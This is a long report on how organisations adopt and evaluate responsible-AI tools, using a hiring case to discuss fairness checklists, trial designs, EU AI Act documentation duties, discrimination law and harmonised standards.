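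A study like this should end by choosing a specific user and decision. In the hiring case, the head of recruitment has to decide whether recruiters may use the ranking after the vendor updates the model. A useful tool would show how many people in each group the model advanced, which group did worse, and whether the gap exceeds the limit set beforehand. It would not need the dozens of other measures in AI Fairness 360.

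### How practitioners shaped a checklist

In co-design, future users help shape a tool while its makers can still change it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) took this approach with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They drafted a fairness checklist while interviewing 14 people about their work, then revised it through 27 workshops with 38 people. Participants put notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or hard to carry out. In the second round, they also discussed storyboards showing the checklist working well and badly.

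Many earlier checklists were organized around principles such as fairness and transparency. Participants wanted one that matched their workflow, so this checklist has six stages, from envisioning a system to revising it after launch. The researchers also identified "pause points", moments when teams already stop and could go through the items.

The checklist contains no fixed thresholds because some participants worried that teams would game them. Instead, teams have to define their own fairness criteria and "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms. These items encourage discussion, but they are poor audit criteria because a team can hardly fail them. The employer needs open questions in its impact assessment and fixed limits for approving a release.

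Many participants expected trouble with consulting affected people and with monitoring fairness after launch. The researchers kept both in the checklist, partly to push organisations to change.

Participants hoped that a checklist would make it easier to raise concerns. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no step for raising objections. Another wanted everyone to have a "big red button" they could press without being seen as a troublemaker. A third had seen accessibility checks make concerns easier to raise at their company, where teams had once released products despite accessibility problems but now held them back. Although this is one person's account of a different subject, it shows what a formal step can achieve when managers support it.

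### How teams adapted it

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own work while thinking aloud. Only three had used it before, so many answers describe what participants thought they would do.

Participants mostly expected product managers to adapt the checklist, with help from data scientists. One healthcare team that used a different checklist went through it at the start of each project, sometimes during a half-day kick-off meeting, and added items on medical privacy. These discussions also served as training. When someone later questioned whether the model should include race or gender, the team could refer to what it had agreed.

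One participant wanted to add the fairness questions to the existing privacy review because teams were tired of reviews. Combining them makes people more likely to answer the fairness questions, but teams could start treating fairness as part of privacy. Others wanted the questions in the software they used to plan and release products. In such software, a task often stays closed once someone completes it, but a team may need to return to a fairness question after every change.

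Some items were also hard to turn into tasks. One participant liked the question about whom a system gives power to or takes power from, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. A designer can avoid this by pairing each question with a possible action. For example, if recruiters might stop reading partway down the ranking, the action could be to show applications in random order.

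The most serious gap was ownership. Participants didn't know who should update the template, judge whether an answer was good enough, or decide whether a release could go ahead. One wanted an RAI adviser with the authority to approve the work, while another feared that a compliance officer's demands would turn the checklist into busywork. Both can be right, so the product team, which knows the system, should write the answers and someone else should approve them. One financial company appointed an ethics lead for each project, and its governance lead told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that no one takes responsibility for a job that belongs to everyone.

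### Choosing the kind of tool

A general tool is cheaper to maintain and lets a company compare its products, but a specific one is more likely to include the questions that matter, such as whether a chat assistant discourages requests for adjustments. The best compromise is usually a short common core with a page for each type of system. Staff should start each new version from the full original, because sections that one project cut may be essential to another. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that missed important sections when it reused a template for a second, apparently similar dataset.

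In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), a data scientist at a consultancy gives a reason to make tools mandatory: "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it." But people can evade requirements. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2025), Viganò, Hauser and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on responsible AI in Swiss organisations or advised them. One said that a business manager set on a project might look for "ways to circumvent such checks".

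A mandatory procedure can also protect the company without changing much. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on how employers responded to anti-discrimination law. She found that personnel procedures could become detached from real reform, and that courts could still treat them as evidence that a company had taken care.

It seems best to require the step and a recorded decision, but let teams help write the questions. At one healthcare analytics company described by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, teams wrote a checklist together, and nobody can deploy a model without completing it.

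Ready-made tools save work, which is why practitioners in the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed praised open-source toolkits. A tool built in-house can fit the company's systems and vocabulary, but somebody has to maintain it after its author leaves. For a small employer, adapting a free form is usually enough. An employer that buys a product still has to supply its own adjustments policy and decide how large a gap is acceptable.

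Automation is most useful for checks that staff must repeat in the same way after every update. Some practitioners Holstein and colleagues interviewed wanted software to scan a whole product for bias, but several expected this to be very hard because fairness depends so much on context. People should therefore answer questions about what a system is for and whether a gap between groups is acceptable. If software drafts the answers, people may simply accept them, as the students in Park and colleagues' red-teaming study usually did.

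### Start-ups

The usual advice to add a tool to an existing review doesn't work if a company has no reviews. Participants from start-ups told Madaio and colleagues in the 2020 study that a checklist would suggest useful questions, but that they had no formal process for any part of software development. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups find it harder than large companies to support RAI work because they are under pressure to survive and release products quickly. The review leaves open how start-ups can maintain clear ownership of this work.

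A start-up can instead attach a few questions to events that happen anyway, such as signing a customer or putting a new version online. One founder can be responsible for the list. In several studies, teams got more support for RAI work once customers asked for it. If the ranking model's vendor is a start-up, the employer's request for results by age group may persuade the vendor's managers to give engineers time to produce them.

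### When no company sees the whole system

Three companies are involved in the employer's chat assistant. The language model's supplier knows how it trained the model but may never see applicants' questions. The contractor knows the assistant's instructions and filters. The employer knows its adjustments policy and receives the complaints. If the assistant wrongly denies someone extra time, each company may have only part of the explanation.

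Deng and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. A company that wants to check its system for bias may need sensitive data that another company holds. They cite Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see what others in the supply chain decided. They also note that few of the studies they reviewed examined these supply chains, so there is little evidence about which remedies work.

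A form written for a company that builds everything itself would suit this employer poorly. The 2020 checklist begins with envisioning a system and defining its data, but Madaio and colleagues note that teams using a pretrained model may be unable to start there. The employer's form should begin with the purchase. For each question the employer can't answer, staff should record which company can, when they asked it and what they received. If nobody answers, staff should write "unknown", as in the impact assessment, and test or restrict the system.

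The three companies should also share a short record with every update, listing the version, date, known failures and a contact person. The employer can add its failed red-team conversations so the contractor can replay them without seeing real applicants' messages.

### The employer's release process

In the hiring case, a release is a new version of either system going live. The privacy lawyer who inherited the RAI role owns the forms. Before finalising them, the lawyer watches the manager of the careers website fill in a draft for the assistant's last update and notes where the manager hesitates or guesses. The head of recruitment then tries the revised version on the ranking model.

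Suppose the vendor updates the ranking model twice a year and the assistant changes four times. Each tool can then enter at a step that already exists:

| Existing step | Tool | Who uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signing or renewal | Questions for the supplier, taken from the impact assessment | Privacy lawyer | 4 hours per contract |
| Request for a new version | Two-page update to the impact assessment | Head of recruitment or website manager | 2 hours |
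| Trial of the ranking model | Comparison of groups against limits set in advance | HR analyst | 8 hours |
| Trial of the assistant | 200 red-team attempts and an automated run of saved questions | Red team | 14 hours |
| Release approval | One-page record of the decision and reasons | System's manager, privacy lawyer and chief operating officer | 1 hour in total |
| Live use | Complaint log and a weekly replay of a few saved tests | Head of recruitment or website manager | 1 hour a month per system |

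The 14 hours cover making the attempts and reading the replies that software flags. The weekly replay is meant to catch any changes a supplier makes to a model without announcing them, since nobody would request a release for those.

The head of recruitment, the website manager and the privacy lawyer can each pause a release by email, without proving that the system is harmful. Only the chief operating officer can lift the pause, and must give a written reason. The head of recruitment should not make the final decision on the ranking model, because the recruitment department gains most from using it.

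People will hesitate to stop a system if they have nothing to replace it with. For the ranking model, the alternative is for recruiters to read every application. For the assistant, the alternative is the previous version or, if the supplier has withdrawn that, a page of approved answers with a person's contact details.

Viganò and colleagues found that companies often have no separate budget for RAI and underestimate the time it takes. Assuming one contract renewal per system, the employer's process takes 38 hours a year for the ranking model and 84 for the assistant, or about 15 working days in total. The recruitment department can take the 38 hours from the time the ranking saves. Last year recruiters read 928 applications instead of 4,000, which saved 256 hours at five minutes each. Even if a gap led to the 67-hour blind review, the department would still save 151 hours, though it would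 also have to pay for New York City's bias audit.

The careers website's budget covers staff time for the assistant. The legal department should pay the outside testers so that the website manager can't save money by cancelling the testing.

Managers also need a reason to do the work well. A Nordic energy company described by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East added "impact awareness" to the performance reviews of its AI and data teams. The employer could assess the two managers on whether they complete agreed fixes on time. It should not reward them for reporting few problems, because they could do that by not looking for any.

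Training can take an hour if it uses a completed example from one of the employer's own releases. Participants in the 2020 checklist study wanted examples like this because a blank form didn't show them how much detail to give. Twice a year, the lawyer reviews the forms, adds questions about new failures, and removes questions whose answers have never affected a decision, unless the law requires them. The mid-2027 review should also add the AI Act duties that apply to hiring systems from 2 December that year.

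## Checking whether a tool improves decisions

The employer's new release process takes about 15 working days a year, which is a good reason to check whether the forms and tests help. A tool should measure what it is meant to measure, people should be able to use it, and using it should change the system or the decisions made about it. These need separate checks because a tool can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the comparison of groups might calculate the impact ratio correctly, but the head of recruitment might mistake a poor ratio for a good one. Or they might understand that the ratio is poor and still ask for the new version to go live.

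### Whether a tool measures what it claims

The simplest way to check a calculation is to enter data with a known answer. Suppose the HR analyst enters invented records for 400 men, 100 of whom the model advanced, and 200 women, 41 of whom it advanced. The tool should return an impact ratio of 0.82.

If a tool judges text, someone has to compare its verdicts with those of people who know the subject. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) did this for an automated judge that reviewed the decisions of medical AI systems. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' reference standard. Of the decisions the judge rated as severe, 71.0% had a lower severity level under the reference standard.

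The same judge's agreement with the reference standard, where 1 is perfect, was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. A company that had checked the judge only on diagnoses would have trusted its harm ratings too much. The clinicians also agreed with each other least about harm, so their 23.5% figure is uncertain too. The employer should therefore check its own grader separately on wrong answers about adjustments and on wording that discourages a request.

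### Disputed methods in government tools

A tool from an official publisher may still use unsound methods. In *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined 18 AI governance tools from governments and international bodies. They found that seven mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised: SHAP, LIME, and fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule.

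SHAP and LIME can mislead because they explain a complex model through a simpler approximation. LIME also samples at random, so a second run can give a different explanation of the same decision. Programmers have built the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold into software used outside the United States and for decisions other than hiring.

| Publisher | What Kaye and Dixon found |
|---|---|
| ChileCompra, Chile's public procurement agency | Standard bidding terms mention LIME as a possible explanation tool |
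| Inter-American Development Bank | Handbook teaches Shapley values, the basis of SHAP |
| NITI Aayog, India | Policy document mentions SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Guidance refers to the four-fifths rule, two fairness toolkits, SHAP and LIME |
| Infocomm Media Development Authority, Singapore | AI Verify software uses SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office | Framework gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |
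| OECD | Catalogue has 15 entries with the disputed methods |

Some of the seven cases are much more serious than others. AI Verify runs SHAP, whereas the Chilean terms only mention LIME as an option. One of the Singapore authority's documents even warns that explanation methods may introduce bias. Kaye and Dixon counted any mention of AI Fairness 360 because the documentation for one of its repair methods cites research based on the 80% threshold, but many users of the toolkit will never use that method. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* overstates the finding by describing the 38% as tools that include "faulty fixes". The 38% is the share of tools that at least refer to a disputed method, and the sample was small.

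The OECD has shown little sign of a correction since. Dixon told VentureBeat in 2023 that the OECD was willing to work on improvements. In its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the OECD now says that it reviews the catalogue twice a year and removes initiatives that nobody has updated for two years. It also says that staff vet submissions for accuracy, yet the disclaimer on the same page describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". The OECD's disclosures state that it does not independently verify what contributors submit. None of these pages links the procedures to the 2023 criticism.

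The catalogue still included SHAP among its metrics in October 2025, and AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists a SHAP toolbox in version 2.0 of the Singapore software. Keeping SHAP is defensible if users also get a clear account of what its charts can't show. Better instructions, including when not to use a method, would be more useful than removing it.

In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared how Canada, Chile and Singapore put AI governance tools into practice. Kaye concluded that publishers should assess tools before releasing them, but that some shortcomings may not appear until people try the tools in context.

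### Why most evaluations stop at usability

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined how researchers and companies test these tools. It distinguishes usability from effectiveness, and both from efficacy, which is whether a tool can produce the desired result under ideal conditions. A checklist that helps volunteers find faults in a quiet room has shown efficacy, but it is effective only if it also leads to better decisions in a team with a deadline.

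They found 243 tools in late 2022 and excluded items such as general principles, single formulas and unavailable software, which left 145. They then chose 27 that varied in type, maker and stage of development, and analysed 37 publications about them.

Most of the evaluations were small qualitative studies of usability, and only four publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two reported "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. A third asserted that its workshop guide was effective, and the fourth pointed out that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

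Many of the tests also left out the conditions that make RAI work difficult. Participants typically used a tool alone on a public dataset, such as US census data from 1994. In a company, someone might find a problem easily but fail to persuade a manager to delay the release. Evaluators often recruited participants through their own networks, and some recruited only within their own company, so the participants may have been unusually interested in the subject.

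Usability can conflict with a tool's purpose. Some tools are meant to make a team stop and reconsider, which busy people may see as a defect. One publication in the sample acknowledged that automation could save users time but reduce their understanding. The employer should therefore be careful about deleting a question just because managers find it slow to answer.

Berman and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so four out of 37 is not an estimate for all RAI tools. They also had access only to public documents in English, and companies may have run better tests in private. Still, only 36.3% of Kuehnert and colleagues' larger sample had any validation, so the variety of Berman and colleagues' sample is unlikely to explain the whole result.

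### What recent experiments offer

Controlled experiments with RAI tools appear to be rare. Deng and colleagues found two among the 161 studies they reviewed. Park and colleagues' 2026 red-teaming study is a useful addition, but it measured what students found and did not track whether anyone changed the product.

Medical researchers have run stronger trials of clinical AI tools. Evaluators of RAI tools can use the same trial designs, although the results apply only to the clinical tools. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised crossover study, in which each participant works under more than one condition. The study tested 101 physicians under three conditions: conventional resources without AI, a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and any resource the physician chose. Physicians performed better in both conditions that allowed AI.

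However, some physicians who could use AI did not. When the researchers compared physicians by actual use, the gap was larger. That comparison is less reliable because the physicians who chose to use AI may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. A company testing an RAI tool should record who was assigned to use it and who did. It should base its main result on a comparison of the randomly assigned groups, since a tool can't improve decisions if people don't use it.

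### A trial with planted faults

The employer can run its own experiment on the two-page form that managers use to update the impact assessment. The experiment uses invented release files, each with one deliberate fault. For example, a file might report results by sex but not by age, or describe a fix that nobody retested. Someone who did not design the form should write the faults, preferably from real incidents, because the form's author would tend to choose faults that the form already covers.

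Suppose 40 recruiters and hiring managers each check one file. The analyst assigns people and files at random, so that 20 people use the form and 20 do not. Everyone gets the same amount of time, because people with the form might otherwise do better only by looking longer. Someone who doesn't know who had the form then decides whether each reviewer found the fault.

| | Found the fault | Missed it | Share found |
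|---|---|---|---|
| With the form | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Without the form | 8 | 12 | 40% |

The 30-point difference looks large, but chance could plausibly have produced it. Fisher's exact test takes the totals as given (22 faults found and 18 missed) and asks how often a random split would put at least this many more of the finds in one group. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the probability of exactly this table is:

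C(20, 14) × C(20, 8) ÷ C(40, 22) = 0.043

Adding the probabilities of more extreme results in the form's favour gives 0.055. Including equally extreme results against the form doubles this to a p-value of about 0.11. If the form made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one trial in nine. The 95% confidence interval (Newcombe's method) runs from about one percentage point worse with the form to 54 points better.

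The employer should conclude that the form looks promising but that the trial was too small to show whether it helps. Even if the true rates were 70% and 40%, a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. To raise that chance to 80%, the usual target, the employer would need about 49 people in each group. If the form raised the true detection rate only from 40% to 55%, each group would need about 186 people.

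Few employers can spare 98 reviewers, but each reviewer can check several files. A careful person tends to find several faults and a careless one to miss several, so five answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from five people. The adjustment is:

inflation factor = 1 + (files per person − 1) × correlation between one person's results

If each person gets five faulty files and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Each group then needs 49 × 1.8 = 88 results, which requires 18 people per group, or 36 in total. The 0.2 is a guess, and a small pilot could provide a better estimate. The final analysis must also allow for repeated results from the same person, because an ordinary Fisher test would treat them as independent and exaggerate the evidence.

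Each person should also get a few files without a fault, because otherwise a form that led people to object to everything would get a perfect score. With five faulty and three clean files at 15 minutes each, the trial takes two hours per person, or 72 hours in total. That is a lot of time for one employer to spend testing a two-page form, so sharing the trial with other employers that use the form would make more sense. All the files must be copies, so that no planted fault can reach a live system.

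### Following a finding to a fix

Finding a fault does not help if the company releases the system unchanged. Berman and colleagues recommend writing down a theory of change, a series of claims about how using the tool should lead to the intended result. For this form, the claims are that managers will use it, that it will help them notice faults, that the chief operating officer will act on what they find, and that the fix will work.

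Suppose the trial's rates of 70% and 40% are right and managers use the form for 90% of releases. The chief operating officer orders a fix for 60% of the faults found, and 80% of those fixes pass a retest. Out of 100 faulty releases:

| | Without the form | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find the fault | 40 | 67 |
| Someone orders a fix | 24 | 40 |
| The fix passes a retest | 19 | 32 |

The form's 30-point advantage in the trial leads to only 13 more repaired releases. If the chief operating officer instead acted on 90% of findings, the company would repair about 29 releases without any form. The employer should therefore log every finding with the decision, the reason, the date of the fix and the retest result. Six releases a year are too few for reliable percentages, but someone can read every case and see at which stage findings are dropped.

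A company with many teams can measure a tool's effect on real decisions. It should start recording decisions several months before it introduces the tool, using the same definitions throughout. A simple before-and-after comparison is still weak evidence, because a new law or a public scandal could make every team more careful over the same period.

A company can measure the tool's effect better by introducing it team by team, in random order, and comparing teams that have it with teams still waiting. Suppose the share of releases in which staff fix a serious fault before launch rises from 20% to 35% in teams with the tool, and from 20% to 30% in teams without it. The estimated effect is 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the teams with the tool would have given 15. Waiting teams may borrow the tool from colleagues, which would hide part of its effect,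 so the company should record when this happens. It also has to keep the tool reasonably stable during the rollout, or later teams will be testing a different version.

### When the harm is too rare to count

RAI staff may reply that their tools prevent serious harms, which are too rare for any trial to measure, and a sample-size calculation supports them. Suppose one in 500 conversations about adjustments leads a disabled applicant to withdraw, and a tool halves that rate. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 23,500 conversations with the tool and 23,500 without it. An employer that has 500 such conversations a year would need 94 years to complete the trial.

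In a ten-week study of an AI adviser in primary care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. If the groups were of similar size, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers learned more by having reviewers examine each case. In three of the seven cases with the tool, clinicians missed or ignored a warning that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Three cases are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens, but they point to a specific problem to fix. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk.

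Even when a harm is rare, a company should measure something, and it can use an intermediate outcome, which is a change that should occur on the way to preventing the harm. A defensible intermediate outcome is clearly connected to the harm, can be counted by someone who doesn't know whether the team used the tool, and is hard to improve without reducing the risk.

| Intermediate outcome | Is it defensible? |
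|---|---|
| Planted faults found, with false alarms | Yes, for detection; it doesn't show what managers do next |
| Confirmed serious faults fixed and retested before release | Yes, if the company also reports how many it found |
| Wrong answers to a set of new test questions | Yes, if the questions resemble real ones and developers haven't seen them |
| Releases paused or changed | Only if independent reviewers judge whether each decision was right |
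| Number of problems reported | Weak: a rise could mean better detection or a worse product |
| Forms completed, training attended or user satisfaction | No: all three can rise while decisions stay the same |

No single measure is enough. Berman and colleagues compare this to schools, where a test meant to measure learning can end up measuring how well pupils take tests. They also suggest involving affected people in deciding what counts as effective. For example, the disability organisation that supplied a red-team tester could tell the employer which mistakes would make an applicant give up, and the employer could give those mistakes the most weight in its test questions.

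## Turning tool output into evidence for regulators

A company can use RAI tools well and still have little to show a regulator. For example, the employer's impact ratio of 0.82 for women is useful as evidence only if someone has recorded which version of the model produced it, which applications it covers, what limit the employer had set and what the employer did next.

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to providers, so the vendor has to meet them for the ranking model. For hiring systems, the vendor also does the conformity assessment itself, so the employer may be the first outsider to read the evidence critically. If the employer became a provider, it would have to produce all of that evidence.

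### The high-risk requirements one by one

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is convenient for checking the current wording of these articles because it marks the July amendments in the text of the Act.

| Requirement | What tools supply | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Assessment forms, lists of harms, red-team results | Reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable |
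| Data governance (Article 10) | Datasheets, counts by group, checks for errors | Evidence that the data suit the people the model will rank |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Model cards, test reports | Design reasons, history of changes, signatures |
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records of inputs, outputs and versions | What recruiters did with each ranking |
| Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Model cards, product notes | Limits that matter in the deployer's own use |
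| Human oversight (Article 14) | Review screens, override buttons, explanation charts | Evidence that people notice and correct bad output |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performance measures, attack tools, security scans | An agreed minimum level |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Policy templates, approval software | Evidence that staff followed the policies for this model |
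| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Dashboards, alerts, complaint logs | Data on what happened to applicants |

For risk management, the vendor has to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level, and test the model against thresholds set in advance. Software can run the tests, but the vendor chooses the thresholds and would have to explain, for example, why an impact ratio as low as 0.70 is acceptable for people looking for a job.

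**Data governance.** The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Suppose 3% of the training applications came from people over 55, compared with 12% of the employer's applicants. A datasheet can report the 3%, but readers can't tell from that figure alone whether 3% is enough, so the vendor also needs to show how well the model works for older applicants. A model trained on past hiring decisions could also reproduce recruiters' old preferences, even if the data contained no errors.

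Ordinary software can log every ranking. The employer should also log whether a recruiter opened the application, because otherwise nobody can reconstruct how the ranking affected the applicant. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a yearly comparison. If applications arrive evenly and the employer deletes logs after six months, about 2,000 of the year's 4,000 rankings would be gone. The employer should keep the logs for longer and justify the period in its data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

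Human oversight requires that people can understand the model's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and overrule or stop it. An override button covers only part of this. If recruiters overrule 1% of rankings, the rankings may be good or the recruiters may accept whatever they see. The employer could test this by moving ten strong applications to the bottom of a copy of the list and counting how many the recruiters find, which would be none if they stop after the first 928.

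The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure. If the vendor declares 90% accuracy, the employer should ask what counted as a correct answer. The figure may mean that the model's output matched past recruiters' decisions 90% of the time, including cases where the recruiters were wrong. To check robustness, a tester could submit the same CV in two layouts and see whether its rank changes.

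Article 17 of the EU AI Act lists 13 subjects that a provider's quality management system must cover, from test procedures to the responsibilities of managers. A provider can use a template to write a policy covering all 13 in an afternoon, so the employer learns more from one completed release file than from the policy.

After the sale, the vendor can see that scores have shifted but not who got a job, so it depends on employers for that data. Once the high-risk rules apply, discrimination caused by the model could count as a serious incident, which the vendor would normally have to report to the authority within 15 days of learning of it.

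### A model card compared with Annex IV

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, under nine points. Vendors often offer a model card instead, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Suppose the vendor of the ranking model sends the employer a good two-page card:

| Annex IV point | In the model card | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Name, version, intended use | Connections to other software, the recruiter's screen, instructions for use |
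| 2. Development | Summary of data and test results | Design choices and reasons, data sources, labelling, security, dated and signed test reports |
| 3. Operation and control | Known limits, accuracy by group | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures, requirements for input data |
| 4. Performance measures | Names of the measures | Why they suit a model that ranks applicants |
| 5. Risk management | A paragraph on ethical concerns | The whole process and the remaining risks |
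| 6. Changes | Date and version number | What the vendor changed over the model's life |
| 7. Standards | Nothing | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | Nothing | A copy |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | Nothing | The monitoring system and plan |

The card contributes to six of the nine points but completes none of them, so a vendor that calls its card "AI Act documentation" is exaggerating. The gaps are not a flaw in the format, since Mitchell and colleagues wanted a summary that many people could read.

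A card might give an impact ratio of 0.90 for women on the vendor's test data. Under the second point, an authority could also ask what the vendor designed the model to predict, which trade-offs it made, who labelled the data, and who signed the test report. If the vendor trained the model to predict who would accept an offer, a good ratio wouldn't show that the highest-ranked applicants are the best qualified.

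The vendor must complete the documentation before it sells the system and keep it for ten years afterwards. Small companies may use a simplified form. The authority can demand the full file, but the employer is entitled only to the instructions for use and whatever its contract provides. The most useful extra documents to ask for are probably the test reports, the list of changes and the monitoring plan.

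### Why a passed fairness metric does not settle a discrimination claim

EU law defines two kinds of discrimination, and neither definition includes a numerical threshold. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or age. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

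In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered how large a gap matters. The case concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords then found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but that the rule was lawful because the government had justified it. A ratio well above 0.80 therefore did not prevent a finding of disadvantage.

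The employer's ratio of 0.82 could lead to a similar argument. If a rejected woman presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. It could point to the 256 hours a year the ranking saves. A court might reply that recruiters could read every application in about 42 working days, and ask why the employer did not have them do so.

Having no figures does not make a company safer. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an employer need not tell a rejected applicant whether it hired someone else, but that a court may take into account a refusal to disclose any information.

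A perfect ratio can also hide direct discrimination. Suppose the model marks down women who mention maternity leave but advances enough other women to bring the ratio to 1.00. The women it marked down could still have a claim. Disability law also requires reasonable accommodation, which depends on what one person needs, so comparing group averages cannot show that the chat assistant handled a particular request for extra time correctly.

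Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2021 that the legal test for discrimination cannot be automated because EU courts rely so heavily on the context of each case. They still recommended statistics as a consistent starting point for evidence, which seems the right way to use them.

Under Title VII in the United States, an applicant claiming disparate impact must first show that a particular practice causes unequal outcomes. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

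*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows why the word "particular" matters. A state agency used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. The pass rate was 54% for Black candidates and 80% for white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency later promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against claims by the people the test had excluded. Likewise, in the hiring case, equal numbers of job offers would not excuse an unfair ranking at the start.

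Correcting the ratio can itself be unlawful. Title VII prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex. A model that advanced the best 35 people from each group would have a perfect ratio but might break this rule.

Age claims fall under a separate statute, which courts in different regions interpret differently. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age, but in 2025 a federal court in California let such a claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, proceed as a collective action. The employer's January comparison would help it answer such a claim, but the employer would also need evidence that the ranking relates to the job.

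### Turning the Act into benchmarks

COMPL-AI is the best-known attempt to turn the AI Act into tests that a computer can run. Philipp Guldimann and colleagues presented it in 2024 as part of a project by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. It applies to large language models, so it is more relevant to the employer's assistant than to its ranking model.

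The team started with six broad principles behind the Act, such as transparency and technical robustness. They read the Act's articles for duties under each principle, rewrote those duties as technical requirements, and matched these to existing benchmarks. For instance, robustness became a test of whether a model still answers correctly when someone rewords the question. The duty to disclose that a user is talking to AI became a test of whether the model claims to be human. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1.

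Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models and found that smaller models tended to do badly on robustness and safety, and that almost all the models had trouble with fairness and diversity. Those models are now too old for their scores to matter, but the method still has the same limits.

Some requirements were hard to measure. The team found no suitable measure of how good a model's explanations are, because researchers do not understand the models well enough. Benchmarks existed for privacy and copyright, but they were too narrow for a good score to be reassuring. Human oversight depends on who uses the product and how, so a tester can't measure it just by sending questions to the model. The same is true of quality management and monitoring after sale.

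The scores also have no legal pass mark. A model with 0.95 on five requirements and 0.40 on fairness would average 0.86, a high score that hides the weak result on fairness. The employer should read the separate scores, then test its assistant on its own adjustments policy. The project mainly contributes an interpretation of the Act that is specific enough for others to criticise.

### Harmonised standards

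Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the detail that the Act leaves out. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission asks a recognised standards body to write a standard, reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Publication gives the standard legal effect, so companies that follow it benefit from the presumption of conformity.

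An annex to each standard, usually called Annex ZA, shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement. The law firm CMS expects auditors and authorities to use this annex to check whether a company's files cover the right duties. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, which the two bodies also missed. A Council of the EU timeline instead gives the new deadline as August 2026, but most of the standards are late by either date.

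In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters then deal with comments from that consultation in the next version, so the first version could contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

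One standard, EN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, now has full legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that it had been published. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records its adoption on 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation created the presumption of conformity, and sources that date the standard to October are referring to this step. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

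The other main standards were still drafts in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. European Parliament Research confirmed in October that they remained in development.

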